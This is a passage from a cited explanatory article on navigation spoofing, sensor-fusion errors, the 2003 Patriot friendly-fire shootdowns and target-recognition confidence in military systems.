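If the attacker adds 0.1 m of false drift at each step, averaging 100 gaps reveals nothing. The error by then is less than 10 m, which may be harmless, but the attacker can continue. After 1,000 steps the error is about 100 m, and the average of all 1,000 gaps is still only 1.8 standard errors from zero. Gusts alone would typically carry the drone about 18 m in 100 steps and 57 m in 1,000 (1.8 × √1000), so a false drift of 100 m is not very surprising. The test can detect a false movement only to the extent that it exceeds the natural movement the designers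 allowed for.

The critical question in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) is whether a hidden attack can make the error grow without limit. In this example, it can if the software only tests each gap separately and the drift is slow, such as 1 m a step. A drift of 5 m a step would fail the test.

Averaging also takes time. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) mentions an earlier method that added up gaps over a period. It needed 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres a second, by which time the reported position would have been 75 metres off. Another method, which used cheap motion sensors in a ground vehicle, needed three minutes. Finer measurements may help, because accelerometers register a gust or a bump in the road at once. A spoofer would have to reproduce each jolt in the false signal as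 it happened.

### The Texas trials of 2012 and 2013

A team at the University of Texas at Austin carried out the best-known public demonstrations of these attacks. In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed to have jammed its radio link and fed it false coordinates. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) called the Iranian claims highly questionable, since the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and their format is public. The US Department of Homeland Security invited the team to test what a spoofer could do to a civilian drone.

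The test took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. The target was a Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone that police forces used. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* gives its price as $80,000. The drone's Kalman filter combined readings from a GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors. The drone hovered about 60 feet above the ground while the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 m away. The false signals matched the real ones to within metres and were stronger, so the receiver switched to them without a visible break. The team then made the receiver report false movement. The autopilot flew the opposite way to compensate, and a safety pilot stood by to stop the drone from drifting out of control.

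The team also forced the drone downwards, even though the drone measured its height with the altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. Its filter still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. When the false signal indicated a climb, the predicted height rose and the altimeter's correct reading removed only part of the error, so the autopilot descended.

The attack was difficult to control because the spoofer's operator needed to know the drone's true location to within metres, in real time. Shepard and colleagues thought it was much easier to make a drone crash than to steer it precisely.

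A year later the team tested an innovation detector at sea against a slow drift. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, describes the trial, held in the Mediterranean in June 2013 aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht. The false signal first moved the yacht's apparent position sideways at half a metre a second, which could pass for an ocean current. The captain steered to keep the apparent position within 200 m of the planned line, which moved the yacht itself off the line. Once the yacht was 200 m off course, the team raised the drift to 2 metres a second.

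The researchers later ran the recorded data through their detector, which compared the GPS position with one calculated from heading and speed. They had set it to run a test every 250 seconds and to give one false alarm a month on average. With more frequent tests, the gap between the two positions would be too small to stand out, and with less frequent ones, the attack might succeed between two tests. They tried five starting times for the tests. The detector never caught the slow drift before the ship was 200 m off course. It caught the faster drift before the ship was 700 m off course in four of the five cases.

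The result comes from one voyage, and the researchers assumed a constant 15 knots because the yacht's speed sensor was broken. Their calculations agree with it, however. In the worst case, about 90% of such attacks would take a ship out of a 200 m corridor without setting off an alarm. If the ship could safely stray 7 km, almost none would take it past that limit undetected. The same detector could therefore protect a ship in the open ocean but be nearly useless on the approach to a harbour.

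Most ships carry a second GPS receiver, but the same false signal reaches both, so both fail together. Ships began carrying the second receiver after an accident that involved no attacker. In June 1995 the GPS antenna cable of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose shortly after she left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to calculating the position from compass and speed alone, and the crew did not notice. They misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 31 km off course. Manufacturers then made the loss of a satellite signal more obvious. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that this does not help against spoofing, because the signal never disappears.

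### Checking satellites against each other

A satellite receiver can also check for errors without any other sensor, a method engineers call receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. Each satellite signal gives the receiver an approximate distance, and it uses these distances to calculate four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Joerger and Pervan (2016) state in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* that a receiver using one satellite system therefore needs four satellites to find its position, five to detect that one of them is faulty, and six to exclude the faulty one.

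Altimeters are a simpler case because height is a single unknown. If two altimeters give 100 m and 130 m, one must be wrong, but the software can't tell which. If three give 100, 101 and 130 m, the third is probably wrong, and the software can leave it out. For satellites, the receiver finds the position that best fits all the distances, then squares the remaining errors, called residuals, and adds them up. It compares the total with a chi-square threshold, as in the innovation test. If the total is too large, it drops one satellite at a time and looks for a set that agrees.

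GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou together put 25 to 35 satellites in view, compared with five to ten from a single system. More satellites make an error easier to detect, but they also make it more likely that at least one is faulty. If every detected fault forced a pilot to abandon a landing approach, using more satellites would lead to more abandoned approaches. Excluding the faulty satellite lets the approach continue, but it raises the risk that the receiver relies on wrong data, because it might exclude the wrong satellite. Similarly, software comparing altimeter readings of 130, 131 and 100 m would reject the 100 m reading, even if that were the only correct one and the other two altimeters had the same fault.

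Checking satellite signals against each other works best when errors are rare and affect one or two satellites at once. A spoofer can replace all the signals. The Texas device produced up to 14 false signals that agreed on one false position, so this check would have found nothing wrong.

### False data that fit the equations

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that false readings can escape this kind of check completely. They studied the software that control rooms use to estimate the state of a power grid from meter readings, but the algebra applies to any estimator of the same form. The readings z relate to the unknown quantities x by z = Hx + e, where the matrix H describes how the system is built and e is random error. The software finds the best-fitting estimate x̂ and sounds an alarm if the residual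 z − Hx̂ is too large.

An attacker can choose any false change c in the unknown quantities, calculate the change Hc that it would cause in the readings, and add Hc to them. The software's estimate then becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), and the two Hc terms cancel, which leaves z − Hx̂, the same residual as before. If the original readings passed, so do the false ones, however large c is. With the altimeters, the attacker changes the original readings of 99, 100 and 101 m to 129, 130 and 131 m. The estimated height rises by 30 m, and the readings agree with each other as well as before.

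A better threshold or use of the residual can't help, because the false readings are exactly those that accurate instruments would produce at a height of 130 m. A consistency check only detects disagreement among the available data, so it can't detect an error that they all share.

The proof assumes an attacker who knows H and can alter the readings before the software uses them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layout of a power grid is hard to obtain, and they used a simplified, linear model of the grid. But in their simulation of a network with 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to put a chosen error into one quantity needed to alter only 10 of the meters in most cases.

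Civilian satellite navigation is easier to attack because the signal format is public and a single transmitter can send the antenna every false signal the attacker needs. The attacker may not need to control all the signals. Suppose a receiver uses nine satellites and an attacker controls six of the signals. The three genuine signals give only three distances, which cannot determine four unknowns (three position coordinates and the clock error), so position and clock error can always change together in some way that leaves those distances the same. The attacker can shift the estimate in this way unnoticed, at least for small shifts, where the equations are close to linear.

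The remedy is information that the attacker cannot alter or imitate. If the attacker cannot reach one of the three altimeters, the readings become 129, 130 and 101 m, which clearly conflict, although the software may then reject the accurate one. Encrypted military signals are hard to forge because an outsider cannot predict them. For ships, Bhatti and Humphreys favour a receiver with two antennas, which can indicate the direction a signal comes from. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while those of a simple spoofer all arrive from one place. Radar reports from other aircraft can also provide a check if they don't depend on the same satellites.

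### Interference in the Gulf

Within 24 hours of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, on 28 February 2026, navigation systems showed ships in the region at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites a count by the shipping intelligence firm Windward of more than 1,100 affected commercial ships that day. By 3 March, another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, had logged 1,735 cases of interference, most lasting three to four hours, involving 655 vessels. The interference continued for months. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

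It is less clear who was responsible. The National calls Iran the main instigator. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* adds the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as possible sources, since jamming can also disrupt incoming weapons that rely on satellites. Jacobs's *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* reports that neither Iran nor any foreign military had admitted to jamming, and that Western analysts thought US forces were probably jamming too, to protect their bases and ships. The signals were mostly meant for drones and missiles, but merchant crews also suffered from them.

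These figures show how common crude interference has become, but not how common slow spoofing is. The analysts noticed ships that jumped inland, crossed land in straight lines or sailed in impossible circles. A sudden jump of 10 km would score 4 million in the hovering drone's innovation test. A ship that a spoofer moved off course by half a metre a second would look normal on the same map, so the analysts wouldn't count it.

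A drone or missile that correctly rejects a false signal still loses its satellite position. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the same hearing that about 3,000 systems in an army brigade depend on space. When asked, he said soldiers with maps and compasses could not replace them effectively.

### Navigating without satellites in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian forces have had more time to adapt. One response is to protect the satellite receiver. UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems* reports that Russia has begun to fit its Shahed-type attack drones with shielded 32-element antennas, up from 16 elements. The other is to navigate without satellites for at least part of the flight.

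Inertial navigation calculates position from accelerometers and gyroscopes inside the vehicle, so an enemy cannot jam it by radio, but small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 1.8 m after a minute and by 180 m after ten minutes. Other sensors can reduce these errors. According to Adevărul's *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă*, Ukrainian military intelligence found an American-made magnetometer in the newest Geran-4 drones, which limits gyroscope drift. The drone still needs an occasional position from outside to correct the remaining error.

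A camera can provide one. The drone carries stored pictures of the terrain along its route, and its computer compares them with the view below to work out the drone's position. The filter uses that position as one more measurement. Cruise missiles have used terrain matching since at least the Gulf War, but Ukrainian engineers made it cheap. Infostart's *Elképesztő új technológiával cselezik ki az ukránok az oroszokat* (2024) describes a system that cost 200 to 500 euros, compared pictures once a minute and kept a drone within about 50 m of its route. That was accurate enough for reconnaissance but rather coarse for precise strikes. A version for about 1,500 euros added gyroscopes and accelerometers like those in mobile phones and needed a comparison only about every twenty minutes.

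Ukraine and Russia both now use the method on long-range weapons. Ukraine began fitting visual positioning modules from the American company Vermeer to its deep-strike drones in summer 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Technological revolution in drone warfare!*, which relays a New York Times Magazine article. By October 2026, investigators had found a Russian image-matching system called Susanin on the Geran-4 and Geran-5.

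There is little independent evidence of how well these systems work. Vermeer's founder and an associate say they have confirmed several hits, but the company gave no specific examples. Most of the information on the Russian side comes from Ukrainian military intelligence and from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president. Fakti.bg's *Flash* notes that the published material does not include Susanin's accuracy in cloud, in poor visibility, or over terrain that has changed.

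Camera navigation is immune to radio interference, but weather, lighting, a changed landscape and poor reference pictures can all make it go wrong. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that a system error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could make a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

A camera is also a rather imprecise check on a satellite receiver. Suppose the hovering drone from the earlier example has the cheap Ukrainian system, and that its error of about 50 m is a standard deviation. After 100 steps of slow spoofing, the filter's estimate is 98 m off. The gap between that estimate and the camera's position has a score of 98²/(50² + 3²), or about 3.8, which is about equal to the 95% threshold. The check would not reliably detect the attack at that point, but it would if the error kept growing. With a camera accurate to 10 m,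 the check would raise the alarm at an error of about 20 m.

A camera system also depends on its stored pictures, which go out of date. UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases* quotes the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse, who says most modules cost between a few thousand dollars and $20,000. He thinks Russia is limited by the supply of modules and by the need for a database of terrain pictures taken at different times of day. Beskrestnov says Russian drones photograph Ukrainian territory almost every day.

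## Combining reports from many platforms

Reports from other aircraft, ships and ground radars can reveal errors that a drone's own sensors miss, such as a slow drift in the position it gets from satellite navigation. A network that combines these reports has to match each report to an object, merge the reports about the same object into one estimate, and decide whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral. A mistake in any of these steps appears on every screen that displays the combined data.

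### Matching, merging and identifying

Suppose a ship tracks two aircraft flying east along the same line. It places A 10.0 km from a reference point and B at 10.4 km, with a typical error of 120 m for each. A radar on shore, with a typical error of 160 m, reports two aircraft at 10.3 and 10.9 km. If both sensors measure the same aircraft, the gap between their readings should have a standard deviation of 200 m (√(120² + 160²)). The ship's software can score each pairing of a ship track with a radar report using the innovation test, which divides the squared gap by its variance.

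The report at 10.3 km is closest to B, with a score of 0.25. But if the software pairs those two, the report at 10.9 km is left with A, which is 900 m away. That pair scores about 20, far above the 99% threshold of 6.63, so the software would probably open a third track for an aircraft that does not exist. The software can avoid this error by comparing complete sets of pairs. Matching the report at 10.3 km with A and the one at 10.9 km with B gives scores of 2.25 and 6.25, which both pass.

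The two gaps, of 300 and 500 m, are also both to the east, so the shore radar may be misaligned or its clock may be wrong. A clock error of 1.6 seconds would shift the reported position of an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second by 400 m. Engineers try to correct such offsets before matching reports, for example by using an aircraft whose position they already know.

A missed match shows one aircraft as two tracks, and an IFF reply may then attach to only one of them, leaving the other unidentified. A false match merges two aircraft into one track, or moves the "friendly" label to the wrong aircraft when two cross. Loosening the matching threshold reduces missed matches but causes more false ones. The crew of the USS Gettysburg had a related problem with IFF replies that did not fit the tracks on their displays.

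The ship merges reports as a Kalman filter does. Its estimate for A moves 36% of the way towards the shore radar's report, to 10.108 km, and the estimate's standard deviation falls from 120 to 96 m. If the shore radar is misaligned, the same step moves every track in the wrong direction and makes each one look more accurate.

Software can assign an identity to an aircraft by starting from how common each kind is and adjusting for the evidence. Suppose there are 20 friendly aircraft in the area for every hostile one, and an aircraft does not answer an IFF query. If hostile aircraft never answer and friendly ones fail to answer 5% of the time, a hostile aircraft is 20 times as likely to be silent as a friendly one. The odds were 20 to 1 that the aircraft was friendly, and its silence makes them even. If it is also descending steeply towards the ship, and hostile aircraft do that five times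 as often as friendly ones, the odds become 5 to 1 that it is hostile.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule. Multiplying the two factors is correct only if, among friendly aircraft, losing IFF and descending steeply are unrelated. But battle damage could cause both, in which case the descent contributes a factor of less than five.

### Counting one report several times

A patrol aircraft measures the position of a vehicle with a typical error of 10 m. Four units each relay the report to headquarters. If the software there treats the four copies as independent measurements, it divides the error by √4 and displays a position accurate to 5 m. The copies contain no new information, so the real error is still 10 m.

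False precision makes the software give too little weight to later evidence. Suppose a second aircraft, also accurate to 10 m, then reports the vehicle 20 m further north. The two aircraft are equally accurate, so the estimate should move halfway, or 10 m. With a calculated error of 5 m, it moves only 4 m. If the software had counted 100 copies of the first report, its calculated error would be 1 m. It would then discard the second aircraft's report, the only new information it had, because the report's score of 3.96 would exceed the 95% threshold of the innovation test.

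Double counting can also occur between two drones. One sends an estimate with a claimed error of 10 m to the other, which has no measurement of its own and sends the estimate back. If the first drone merges the returned estimate with its original as if they were independent, the variance halves and the claimed error falls to 7.1 m. After ten such exchanges the claimed error is 0.3 m, although neither drone has measured anything new.

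Labels can prevent double counting if each measurement keeps a unique number, so that a receiver can ignore measurements it has already used. The Link 16 network also limits the problem by normally making only one unit responsible for reporting each track. But once a unit has blended several reports into one estimate, a receiver can't separate them. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), a commentary on military AI, recommends that displays show which coalition sources contributed and when the sensors last updated. That would at least let an operator notice when several reports have the same origin.

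Covariance intersection is a method for cases where nobody knows how much the reports overlap. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published it in 1997. Ordinary merging adds up the precision of the reports, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the variances of two reports, V is the variance of the combined report, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to minimize V. If each report has an error of 10 m, both variances are 100, so V is 100 for any weight and the claimed error stays at 10 m. The same holds for any number of copies, and for an echo from another drone.

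Covariance intersection loses precision when the sources really are independent. Four independent measurements, each accurate to 10 m, would justify a combined accuracy of 5 m, but covariance intersection still gives 10 m. If one report is accurate to 10 m and another to 20 m, it uses only the better one, while ordinary merging would reach 8.9 m. Understating an estimate's precision can also cause matching errors, because the software will accept reports from further away, including some about other vehicles.

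The loss is smaller when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one radar is accurate to 10 m east to west but only 100 m north to south, and a second radar is the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 m in both directions, compared with 10 m if the software could safely assume that the radars' errors were independent. A sensible compromise is to use ordinary merging for sources known to be independent and covariance intersection for the rest. Covariance intersection guarantees a cautious result only if no report understates its error. If a spoofed drone reports a position that is 98 m off but claims it is accurate to 2.4 m, the method will accept the 2.4 m figure.

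### Contradictory identities

Systems can average several reports of an aircraft's position, but not reports that disagree on whether it is an enemy fighter or an airliner. In the 1960s the statistician Arthur Dempster published a rule for combining evidence of this second kind, which Glenn Shafer developed into a general theory in 1976. The theory divides the belief based on each source among the possibilities and can leave some of it undecided. For example, a radar that can tell an aircraft from a missile, but not whose aircraft it is, might assign 80% to "enemy jet, friendly jet or airliner" and leave 20% open because the object could still be a missile.

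Dempster's rule combines reports from two sources. It pairs each answer from one source with each answer from the other and multiplies the beliefs assigned to them. It then discards the products of contradictory pairs and rescales the rest to add up to 100%.

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule for combining evidence can give absurd results. His example was two doctors making a diagnosis, but the same problem applies to air defence. Suppose one source gives a 99% probability that an aircraft is an enemy and 1% that it is an airliner, while another gives 99% that it is friendly and 1% that it is an airliner. The rule multiplies the probabilities for each pair of answers and discards the pairs that contradict each other. Only airliner with airliner remains, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule then rescales this to 100% and concludes that the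 aircraft is certainly an airliner, even though both sources gave that a probability of only 1%.

Defenders of the rule reply that this result follows from the sources' reports. The first source gave "friendly" a probability of zero and the second gave "enemy" a probability of zero, so if both are right, only an airliner is possible. The logic is valid, but a warship should not act on the assumption that both sources are right when they disagree so strongly.

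One remedy is to report the conflict. A display could show, next to the answer, that the rule discarded 99.99% of the combined belief before rescaling. In a variant by the engineer Ronald Yager, the software counts the conflicting share as undecided instead of rescaling. Shafer proposed another remedy, discounting each source by its reliability. If each is 90% reliable, the software reduces each source's stated beliefs by a tenth and adds the amount removed to "undecided".

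A Bayesian calculation does no better if it assumes that every source is working properly. If the three identities are equally likely beforehand, it multiplies the same numbers and also arrives at 100% for the airliner. It gives a reasonable answer if it includes a chance that a source is broken. The last row of the table assumes that each source is broken 10% of the time and that a broken source favours no identity over another.

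| Treatment | Enemy | Friendly | Airliner | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Yager's variant, without rescaling | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Dempster's rule, sources 90% reliable | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Bayes, sources never broken | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Bayes, each source broken 10% of the time | 48.6% | 48.6% | 2.8% | – |

The choice between Dempster and Bayes therefore matters less here than whether the designers allowed for a faulty source. The Bayesian version has the advantage of also testing the sources. The reports lower the chance that both are working from 81% to about 0.1%, so a technician has good reason to check them. Dempster's approach is more convenient when nobody knows how common each kind of aircraft is, because the software can leave belief undecided instead of using an invented starting figure. But both methods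 depend on an estimate of reliability, and an estimate from peacetime trials may be badly wrong once jamming starts.

### Faulty and lying participants

A captured drone, or one with a faulty radio, may send different reports to different neighbours. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out how many participants a group needs to reach agreement despite such conflicting reports. They presented the problem as a story about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack.

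Three participants are too few to cope with one traitor. Suppose drone A gives the orders to drones B and C. B receives "attack" from A, but C reports that A told it to hold. If C is lying, B should attack, as its loyal leader ordered. If A sent two different orders, B and C should at least do the same thing. B can't tell which has happened, because it receives identical messages in both cases. If B and C always follow A, a treacherous A can make B attack while C holds. If they hold whenever messages conflict, a lying C can keep B out of a loyal leader's attack.

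A fourth drone solves the problem. Each of the three followers sends the other two the message it received from A, then goes with the majority of the three versions. If one follower passes on a false version, the other two versions outvote it. If A is the traitor, the three loyal followers all compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, agreement with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 participants, so tolerating two traitors takes seven participants, and a swarm of 100 can tolerate 33.

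The limit applies only to unsigned messages. With digital signatures that nobody can forge, C can't misquote A, and the loyal drones can agree however many traitors there are. A captured drone can still sign false reports of its own. The proofs also assume that messages arrive within a known time. Jamming can break that assumption, and the other drones then can't tell whether a silent drone is destroyed, out of contact or a traitor.

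If all 100 drones run the same flawed recognition model, they can also agree on a wrong answer even when none is compromised or misreports its results. A majority vote can fail in a mixed swarm too. If 60 drones run the flawed model and 40 run a better one, the wrong answer wins 60 to 40. Counting one vote per model would produce a tie, which at least reveals the disagreement.

Another approach is to give more weight to the sources most likely to be right. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) applies this to vehicles at a road junction that must decide whether a pedestrian is ahead. It ranks the vehicles by measurable qualities such as distance and viewing angle. One vehicle counts as an expert for another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. If one is closer but the other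 has a better angle, neither is an expert for the other. Under the paper's "n-expert" rule, a vehicle changes its answer only when all its chosen experts contradict it.

The n-expert rule can be more accurate than a majority vote. If three vehicles make independent errors 5%, 30% and 30% of the time, their majority is wrong about 11% of the time, more than twice as often as the best vehicle alone. If a vehicle that is wrong 30% of the time instead has two experts with error rates of 5% and 10%, the n-expert rule lowers its error rate to about 4.7%, slightly below the better expert's. But Saidi and colleagues caution that collaboration does not always raise reliability, and that the result depends heavily on the quality of the group and the rule it uses.

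Vehicles that combine their reports to detect a pedestrian are all designed to avoid hitting one. In war, ranking drones by distance and angle measures how well each can see the target, not whether its reports are truthful, so a captured drone hovering over the target would rank first. A network could instead base trust on how often each drone's past reports were correct, but an enemy controlling a drone could send accurate reports for weeks and then a false one at a critical moment.

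### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery uses radar and a computer to track and classify objects, and it can fire either automatically or with the crew's approval. Its main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

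The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged the defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none of these caused damage or casualties. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. If the computers had misclassified one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, they would have raised 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The board added that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown.

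The first aircraft hit was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. As it descended through about 18,000 feet, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The system queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator. According to FlightGlobal, the crew fired at a range of 25 km while monitoring up to 50 tracks. An incoming missile at twice the speed of sound would have covered that distance in about 40 seconds.

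The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors, including the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The inquiry thought that criteria based on the missiles Iraq had would have been much narrower.

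The Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, had passed a check before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew could follow the procedures for aircraft without IFF only if they knew it had failed. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the missile battery had not loaded. The inquiry counted that as a contributory factor, though Mode 1 might not have helped if the power failure disabled both modes.

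The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Better links would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace and probably the missing codes. The inquiry thought the wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. Waiting might also have saved the aircraft, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

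Scharre describes this as the simultaneous failure of three independent safeguards: automatic identification, IFF and the human operator. The British findings suggest that they were far from independent. The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics that identified a hostile missile. The crew then relied on the computer's classification and could check it only against the same missing reply, so the failed IFF set weakened all three safeguards. US Central Command's investigation, as reported in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. This is consistent with the British account, in which the procedures themselves contributed to the shootdown.

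### The F/A-18 over Karbala

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes one of two accounts of how it happened, Central Command's summary, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Operators at all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

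People double count evidence when they treat reports with the same cause as independent. The Defense Science Board's rough ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile gives starting odds of 4,000 to 1 against a missile. If a report of a missile is 100 times as likely when there is one as when there isn't, one report leaves the odds at 40 to 1 against. Three independent reports would make them 250 to 1 in favour. But if all three have the same cause, such as a flight path that Patriot software tends to misread, they provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are still 40 to 1 against.

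Hawley (2017) gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. He had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and studied both shootdowns for the Army. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18.

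The accounts disagree about whether the radars were tracking the jet at all, and whether anyone meant to fire. Scharre's version closely follows Hawley's but adds little independent support, because he relied partly on correspondence with Hawley. The Defense Science Board wrote that it often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it recorded that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile, which fits both accounts.

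False tracks were already a familiar problem. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, signals from friendly radar planes, jamming pods, airport radars and communications systems interfered with Patriots in the 1991 Gulf War. The remedies included software changes and makeshift shrouds for the backs of the radars. Patriot units also switched from automatic to manual firing during that war.

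### Connections that help and connections that don't

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It also found that the Patriots, radar planes and Aegis warships could not share one picture because they lacked the necessary links, overall design and ability to match tracks from different sensors, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It recommended fixing IFF, providing safe return corridors for aircraft, improving connections and giving operators more control.

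Better connections would probably have helped the Tornado, since the battery that shot it down had little information from outside. It is less clear that they would have helped the F/A-18. According to Central Command, the batteries and the command centre were connected, and exchanging reports made everyone more confident in the error. A second Patriot battery is a poor check on the first if both use the same criteria. A radar plane that had followed the jet from its target, or the carrier's list of returning aircraft, would have been a much better check.

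After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriots' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. That made another mistake less likely, but Hawley says it effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because crews often have too little time to ask before a ballistic missile arrives. No more ballistic missiles came. The Army later changed the chain of command for firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The board recommended more operator control, but this is of limited use if operators have not learned when the system is likely to be wrong.

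Friendly forces still shoot each other down. On 2 March 2026 three US F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that early statements pointed to Kuwaiti air defences, but later reports, citing unnamed sources, blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to air activity as Iranian drones approached. Officials had not confirmed this, and the reports do not explain why the pilot might have mistaken three American jets for enemies.

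## Recognising targets in conditions the model has not seen

A friendly aircraft can identify itself by radio, but a truck on a road does not, so a drone has to recognise it by its appearance. The software for this is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with millions of adjustable constants. Engineers train the network by running a labelled picture through it, comparing the result with the label, and adjusting the constants slightly so that the right answer would have scored higher. They repeat this with the next picture. A single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images.

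### From pixels to scores

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record brightness. The first steps of the network combine neighbouring numbers into measures of edges and textures. Later steps combine these into measures of larger patterns, such as a row of wheels, and the last step calculates a raw score for each class of object. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for a truck, 1 for a bus and 0 for a tank. A formula called softmax turns them into percentages by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The results are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the truck gets 93.6%, the bus 4.7% and the tank 1.7%.

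These percentages add up to 100% even if the picture contains none of the three. If the camera films a heap of warm rubble, the raw scores might be −2, −5 and −6. All three are much lower than before, but softmax depends only on the differences between them, which are the same, so the software labels the rubble a truck with 94% confidence. A high percentage means that the picture resembles a truck much more than a bus or a tank, even if it doesn't look like a truck at all.

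Confidence can rise as a picture becomes stranger. If an unusually hot engine doubled all the measures that go into the last step, the raw scores would double to 8, 2 and 0, and the truck's share would rise to 99.7%. In 2019 Matthias Hein and two colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, scaling up almost any input far enough brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. A real camera can't produce such extreme inputs because pixel values have an upper limit, but the proof shows that confidence need not fall as pictures become less like the training data.

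### When 95% confidence means 80% accuracy

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is right in 95% of the cases where its confidence is 95%. Engineers check this by grouping test detections by confidence and counting how many in each group are correct.

| Stated confidence | Detections | Right, if calibrated | Actually right | Gap |
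|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 | 15 points |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 72 | 8 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 58 | 2 points |

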